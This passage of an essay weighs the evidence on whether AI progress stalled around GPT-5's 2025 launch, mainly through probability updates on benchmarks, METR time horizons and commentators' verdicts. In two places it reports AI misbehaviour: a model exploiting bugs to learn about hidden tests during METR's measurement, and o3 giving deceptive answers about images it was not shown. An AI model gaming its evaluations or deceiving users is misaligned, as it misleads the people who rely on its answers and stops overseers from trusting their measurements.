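By July, unfinished training no longer seemed to be the problem. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* relays a New York Times report that Meta had finished training Behemoth, held it back because its internal performance was underwhelming, and stopped testing it when a new research group took over. Meta replied that it still planned to release leading open-source models but had never released everything it developed. In August, the new group abandoned Behemoth and began another model from scratch, according to Slashdot's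 *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

A lack of computing power doesn't explain the failure. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips. If the model learned from all 30 trillion tokens in the Llama 4 dataset, training took about $5\times10^{25}$ operations, which those chips could perform in roughly seven weeks at the speed Meta reported. In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues listed possible reasons why companies hadn't released larger models they had trained. One was that the models weren't enough of an improvement, which seems to have been true of Behemoth.

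Much of the evidence is specific to Meta. Eleven of the 14 researchers behind the first Llama paper had left, and a different team built the later models. Llama 4 was also Meta's first use of the mixture-of-experts design. Wolfe's *Llama 4* explains that this design is much harder to train than a conventional network. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* (2025) called Behemoth an "epic fail" and described Meta's later attempt to rebuild its team with enormous pay offers, which makes sense if Meta blamed its own organisation.

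In the Dow Jones article, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University drew a broader conclusion, saying that progress was "quite small across all the labs". He had some evidence for this, since GPT-5 was late and Anthropic still hadn't released the large Claude 3.5 model it had promised. But within about a week Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and the time horizons of the best models METR tested kept rising quickly through the rest of 2025.

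Behemoth, GPT-4.5 and the missing Claude model were all attempts to get a better model mainly by making it larger, so their delays weren't independent evidence of a general stall. Together they were good evidence that this approach was yielding poor gains at the time. They were weak evidence about reasoning models, which were improving quickly at the same companies.

### Which weak launches should change minds

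A weak launch is strong evidence about the frontier only if the product is a flagship and testers use it at full effort, with the highest reasoning setting, enough tokens and suitable software. GPT-4.5 was large and expensive, but it lacked the method that was then producing the biggest gains.

Outsiders also need a good estimate of the gap between the product and the best unreleased model, and some reason to think the gap hasn't recently widened. A developer doesn't meet this condition if it has just postponed a model for safety reasons, or if its best model is known only from the developer's own description, as Behemoth was.

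The tasks have to be hard, but not so hard that every model fails. Four of the five models that Epoch first tried on its Erdős problems scored zero, so the results couldn't show which of those four was better. The scoring has to be trustworthy too. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. For example, the model exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

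Finally, several leading developers have to disappoint at about the same time, and not all because of the same shortage or failing method. In the original worked example, a disappointing flagship lowers the probability that the frontier is on trend from 70% to 29%. A second disappointment, from an independent developer that is usually at the frontier, would lower it to about 7%. If a third developer then released a model that clearly solved harder problems than any before it, the first two failures would be evidence only about their developers.

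## The GPT-5 launch, read step by step

This example starts with a reader who, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, thinks there is a 70% chance that the capability frontier is advancing at its recent pace and a 30% chance that it has stalled. Each piece of evidence below is given two assumed probabilities, one for seeing it if the frontier is on trend and one for seeing it if the frontier has stalled. These probabilities are judgements, and anyone who finds one implausible can replace it and redo the calculation.

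### Launch day

OpenAI had set very high expectations. Altman advertised the launch with a still from a Star Wars film. On the livestream he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Marcus's *GPT-5*, which calls the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", reports that many people seemed to sincerely expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can).

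Most people tried the default product, which usually answered with the fast model and had a broken router for part of the first day. In the earlier worked example, the chance of disappointment was 51% if the frontier was on trend and 81% if it had stalled. For GPT-5 both should be higher, say 75% and 90%, because expectations were so high that no ordinary step forward could have met them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.83, which lowers the reader's belief that the frontier is on trend from 70% to 66%.

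Bettors reacted more strongly. On the prediction market Polymarket, OpenAI's chances of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. But this bet was about OpenAI's rank among its rivals, not frontier capability.

The name is a separate clue. Wildeford relays rumours in *GPT-5* that OpenAI had considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but found each of them wanting. Marcus had expected the company to save it for something remarkable, and admits he was wrong. A company about to make another leap like GPT-4 would probably have waited. But if progress now comes in small steps, no single model will ever earn the name, and OpenAI had to use it eventually. The reader might put the chance of OpenAI giving the name to a modest model at 70% if progress is on trend and 80% if it has stalled, which lowers the belief that progress is on trend to 63%. The two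 figures are close because the name had already caused some of the disappointment, which shouldn't be counted twice.

### Three verdicts

Marcus argues that GPT-5 was an incremental improvement, whereas people widely saw GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances. It was barely better than xAI's month-old Grok 4, and worse on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. It also made mistakes he had been describing for years, such as breaking the rules of chess and confusing parts and wholes in images. He attributes these mistakes to a basic weakness of neural networks, which do badly on problems unlike those they trained on. He concludes that making models larger won't lead to AGI, and that developers should combine neural networks with explicit models of the world.

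The launch was a poor test of that conclusion because GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5. Marcus concedes that GPT-5 answered several of his first questions correctly and may be a moderate improvement. He uses "hitting a wall" to mean "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". Benchmark scores could keep rising on trend even if all of that were true, so a reader can accept much of his argument without becoming more confident of a stall.

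The familiar mistakes are almost no evidence about the pace of progress. Two weeks before the launch, Marcus had published predictions for GPT-5 that he copied almost word for word from his 2022 essay about GPT-4, changing the version number. He was proud of how well the original had held up, but people widely saw GPT-4 as a radical advance. Predictions that come true for both a radical advance and a modest one can't show which has happened. If the chance of seeing these mistakes is 95% when progress is on trend and 98% when it has stalled, the belief that progress is on trend slips to 62%.

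Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, thought GPT-5 was an incremental improvement, "very on-trend", and should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. He thought OpenAI had concentrated on the speed, price and reliability that mattered to most of its users, and that progress was as fast as he had previously believed. He left his median date for AGI at 2033. One of his readers pointed out that an on-trend result should still push the median slightly later, because it makes very early dates less likely.

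In *GPT-5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agreed that OpenAI had botched the release and oversold the model. He worried that decision-makers in Washington were getting the false impression that progress had stalled. He compared the reaction to the one in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 and many people wrongly concluded that China had caught up. This time, he argued, similar errors made a model look worse than it was. People judged the fast default when they should have judged GPT-5 Thinking or Pro. They assumed that OpenAI had put far more computation into GPT-5 than it had. They also overlooked the gains that o1 and o3 had already made since GPT-4.

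The comparison with R1 strengthens this argument because it applies the same kinds of reasons to an overpraised model as to an underrated one. The argument is weaker where Thezvi notes that use of OpenAI's models rose after the launch and that the stock market barely reacted, since both are little evidence of what the best AI can do. Calling Thinking and Pro "clearly" the best in their classes also goes too far, given Grok 4's lead on ARC-AGI-2.

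Press coverage soon turned negative, but much of it drew on the same few reactions. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus mentions that his essay had over 163,000 views and that a Futurism article cited him. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* also quotes him, and mentions that more than 4,000 people petitioned to get GPT-4o back. Someone who lowered their estimate of frontier capability after each article would have counted Marcus's opinion several times. The petition shows how much people liked GPT-4o, which scores much lower than GPT-5 on benchmarks.

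### The reasoning model and Pro

OpenAI's system card names gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. Gpt-5-thinking improved more over o3 than gpt-5-main did over GPT-4o when tested with web access on questions like those ChatGPT users ask.

| | gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of factual claims with an error | 26% lower | 65% lower |
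| Share of answers with a major error | 44% lower | 78% lower |

The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, also gave fewer deceptive answers. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, its rate was 9%, compared with 87% for o3. People who only used the fast default saw little of this improvement. But OpenAI had trained the model specifically to flag impossible tasks, and the factual claims were graded by another model, whose grades matched those of human checkers 75% of the time. On SimpleQA without web access, the share of wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%. Targeted training could produce gains like these even if frontier progress had stalled, so the reader might put the chance of seeing them at 50% if progress were on trend and 40% if it had stalled.

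GPT-5's results against other models were mixed. Grok 4 scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5 scored 10%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, while GPT-5 led by 91% to 84% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. Wildeford adds that GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a software test. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released a month earlier, did better than GPT-5 on machine-learning competitions and freelance programming. Other models' higher scores don't lower the frontier, but they mean GPT-5 didn't raise it on those tests. If the chance of these mixed results is 65% when the belief is true and 70% when it is false, they lower the belief from 62% to 60%. The gains in reliability then raise it to 66%.

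The Pro version doesn't seem to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5. It runs the reasoning model several times in parallel, and Epoch AI gives it 150.3 on the ECI, compared with 150 for ordinary GPT-5. The uncertainty is a couple of points either way, so Pro may be somewhat better than the scores suggest, particularly on the hardest problems.

The most discouraging result in the system card comes from a test of 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Models had to find the cause of each problem using the original code and experiment data. Gpt-5-thinking scored highest, at 2%, so its gain over o3 was at most two percentage points. Someone who expected AI to speed up its own development soon could fairly have been disappointed.

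The result is much weaker evidence about whether progress had stalled, because every model scored close to zero. The problems were also far harder than METR's. METR's fitted curve, based on the two time horizons it measured for GPT-5, implies that the model would complete roughly a quarter of METR's eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's problems had each taken a team more than a day, and they came from real, messy research. The chance of a near-zero score might be 90% if progress was on trend and 95% if it had stalled, so the result lowers the belief that progress was on trend by only about a percentage point.

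### The time horizon

The best evidence was available on launch day, in a part of the system card that few ChatGPT users would have read. METR had tested gpt-5-thinking for three weeks and put its 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. tdko, a LessWrong user, compared this with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record holder. o3 had come out 113 days earlier. If horizons double every 196 days, METR's long-run estimate, its 92 minutes should have grown to

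$$92\times2^{113/196}\approx137\text{ minutes}$$

which is 2 hours 17 minutes. Such a perfect match is luck, since METR's 95% interval ran from about 65 minutes to four and a half hours.

Wildeford had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. The result fits his forecast well, but a horizon no longer than o3's would have fit too, so the match is weaker support for the trend than it looks. If the frontier is on trend, a reader might give a horizon of two to three hours a 50% chance. If progress has stalled, a result near those of o3 and Grok 4 is more likely, but measurement noise or extra training on software could push it past two hours, perhaps 25% of the time. On these estimates, the result doubles the odds that the frontier is on trend. Together with the small reduction for the research test, this raises the belief from 66% to 78%.

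OpenAI also told METR that it knew of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve GPT-5's performance. If that was true, METR had not greatly underestimated the model. The assurance doesn't cover other models OpenAI may have had.

That month METR (2025) wrote that AI's ability to work autonomously may recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend. People who only followed the press would have gotten the opposite impression.

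In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated both models' horizons on a larger set of tasks and got 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 121 for o3. The new ratio of 1.8, up from 1.5 in the August figures, implies a doubling time of about 137 days between the two models. If METR's March 2026 correction took the full 20% off GPT-5 and nothing off o3, the ratio would be 1.4. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that many people overstate its precision, and two models four months apart are too few to establish a doubling time. Still, GPT-5 is well ahead of o3 at all three ratios.

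Wildeford also concluded that GPT-5 ruled out very rapid progress from scaling up reinforcement learning. The o3 preview had led some people to expect such progress, and he argued that if they had been right, GPT-5 should have been a leap. A LessWrong commenter made a similar case from the time horizon at 80% reliability, which had risen only from 20 minutes to 25. But on the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, it would have to reach four hours by the end of the year.

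This is good evidence, but "rules out" is too strong for a product that OpenAI had built to be cheap. Suppose someone gives very rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks GPT-5 had a 50% chance of being ordinary without it. If they are sure OpenAI would sell its best model, they might put the chance of an ordinary GPT-5 under very rapid progress at 10%, which lowers their belief in such progress to 2%. If they think OpenAI might well keep that model back, they might put the chance at 30%, which lowers their belief only to 6%. Just weeks before the launch, OpenAI had announced an unreleased model with a gold-medal result in mathematics.

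### Which model to compare it with

Much of the disagreement was about which earlier model to compare GPT-5 with. The table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores, which vary slightly between editions.

| Earlier OpenAI model | Released | ECI | GPT-5's gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147 or 148 | 2 or 3 | 13 to 19 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 3 | 9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7 | 11 |
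| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 126 | 24 | 10 |

GPT-5's gain ranges from 2 to 24 points depending on the comparison, but the yearly pace of improvement varies only about twofold. For a subscriber who regularly used o3, the gain was 3 points. For someone who had always used GPT-4o and whose questions now went to GPT-5's reasoning model, it was 21. Both could describe their experience accurately and still disagree about whether AI was improving quickly.

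The name encouraged people to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4 and expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The total gain since GPT-4 was large, but OpenAI had already released most of it under other names. Wildeford thinks o1 should have been called GPT-5. The August 2025 model would then have been a routine update with a 7-point gain, and few people would have drawn broad conclusions about AI from it, although its abilities would have been the same.

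Epoch AI compared the benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements both times. But it used the benchmarks that were prominent in each period, and benchmarks tend to become prominent when models start to make progress on them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models had improved since GPT-4, but not that the two jumps were equally large.

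How much progress a comparison shows depends on the kind of models compared as well as their release dates. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted by thezvi, points out that progress looks steady at any given speed and price, and faster among the slower, more expensive models. Someone who compares one fast default model with the next will therefore see the slowest progress.

To measure progress at the frontier, GPT-5 should be compared with the best model available shortly before it, adjusted for the time between them. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over the 113 days since o3 was 4.3 points, and GPT-5 gained about 3. That is a little slow, but Epoch's 90% interval for o3 alone spans more than 3 points. A developer might also gain a point or two by tuning its model even if the frontier had stalled. If a gain of this size has a 30% chance on trend and a 20% chance in a stall,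 the index favours the trend by 1.5 to 1. Because the index combines many separate tests, it should replace the mixed results against rivals in the calculation. That substitution would raise the final belief from 78% to about 85%.

### The following year

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1, came out on 13 November 2025 and scores 150.3 on Epoch's index, practically the same as GPT-5. Five days later, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154. That is 4 points more than GPT-5 in 103 days, a rate of 14 a year, which kept the public frontier on trend. Anyone who followed only OpenAI would have seen three months without progress and could easily have taken that as confirmation of a stall.

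GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models on the index when it came out, and Epoch AI now lists it as joint 71st of 242. According to Epoch, the best score is now 173, which is 23 points above GPT-5's. Epoch finds that the best scores have risen at a steady rate since September 2024, so progress did not slow down after GPT-5.

Gemini 3 Pro alone should have changed the reader's estimate more than anything they learned in August. If the frontier was on trend, the chance of a public model at least 4 points better within four months was perhaps 60%. If it had stalled, the chance was perhaps 5%, allowing for measurement error or a sudden recovery. The odds that the frontier was on trend therefore rise twelvefold, which raises the probability from 78% to 98%.

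### The evidence by weight

The table ranks the observations by how much each should move someone who starts at 70% and learns nothing else.

| Observation | Chance if on trend | Chance if stalled | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro gains 4 ECI points (November 2025) | 60% | 5% | 97% |
| METR's time horizon is between 2 and 3 hours | 50% | 25% | 82% |
| GPT-5 gains 3 ECI points on o3 | 30% | 20% | 78% |
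| The reasoning model makes far fewer errors | 50% | 40% | 74% |
| The default product disappoints | 75% | 90% | 66% |
| OpenAI gives the name to a modest model | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| GPT-5 trails rivals on some tests | 65% | 70% | 68% |
| It scores 2% on OpenAI's research problems | 90% | 95% | 69% |
| It makes familiar mistakes | 95% | 98% | 69% |

Public discussion in August 2025 was mostly about the five observations in the bottom half of the table. Together they lower the estimate only from 70% to about 59%, which is still far from concluding that progress had stopped. The time horizon affects the August estimate most. If it favours the trend by 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, the estimate at the end of the month is 73% instead of 78%. If it favours the trend by 3 to 1, the estimate is 84%.

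### Who reasoned well

The later record agrees with Wildeford and thezvi, but that alone doesn't show they reasoned well. Someone who was 98% sure in August that the frontier was on trend because OpenAI was secretly hiding AGI would also have been right about the trend. They would have given the outcome about 1.26 times the probability that a reader at 78% did, despite a far worse argument. Some of the later progress also had causes that nobody could have inferred from the launch. OpenAI's base models stayed at roughly the same level until at least December 2025 and only then began to improve quickly.

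Wildeford reasoned best about the frontier, given the evidence available in August 2025. He compared the result with his own numerical forecast, relied more on outside tests than on first impressions, and accepted that experts found GPT-5 unimpressive. His main mistake was treating a cost-optimized product as decisive evidence against very rapid progress.

Thezvi was better at explaining why people disagreed, because he separated the fast default from the reasoning versions, and the latest improvement from the total progress since GPT-4. He was less careful with evidence for his own view. He treated almost every complaint as a misunderstanding and didn't say what result would have convinced him that progress had slowed.

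Marcus was right that GPT-5 would fall short of what Altman had promised. He was also right about OpenAI's position, writing that GPT-5 was unlikely to stay ahead for more than a couple of months. Google overtook it in a little over three. But he took one company's modest release as evidence against a whole approach to AI. The model had probably not been scaled up, and he would have expected its mistakes either way. His claim that larger models alone won't lead to AGI may still be correct, because a year of rising benchmark scores doesn't test it.
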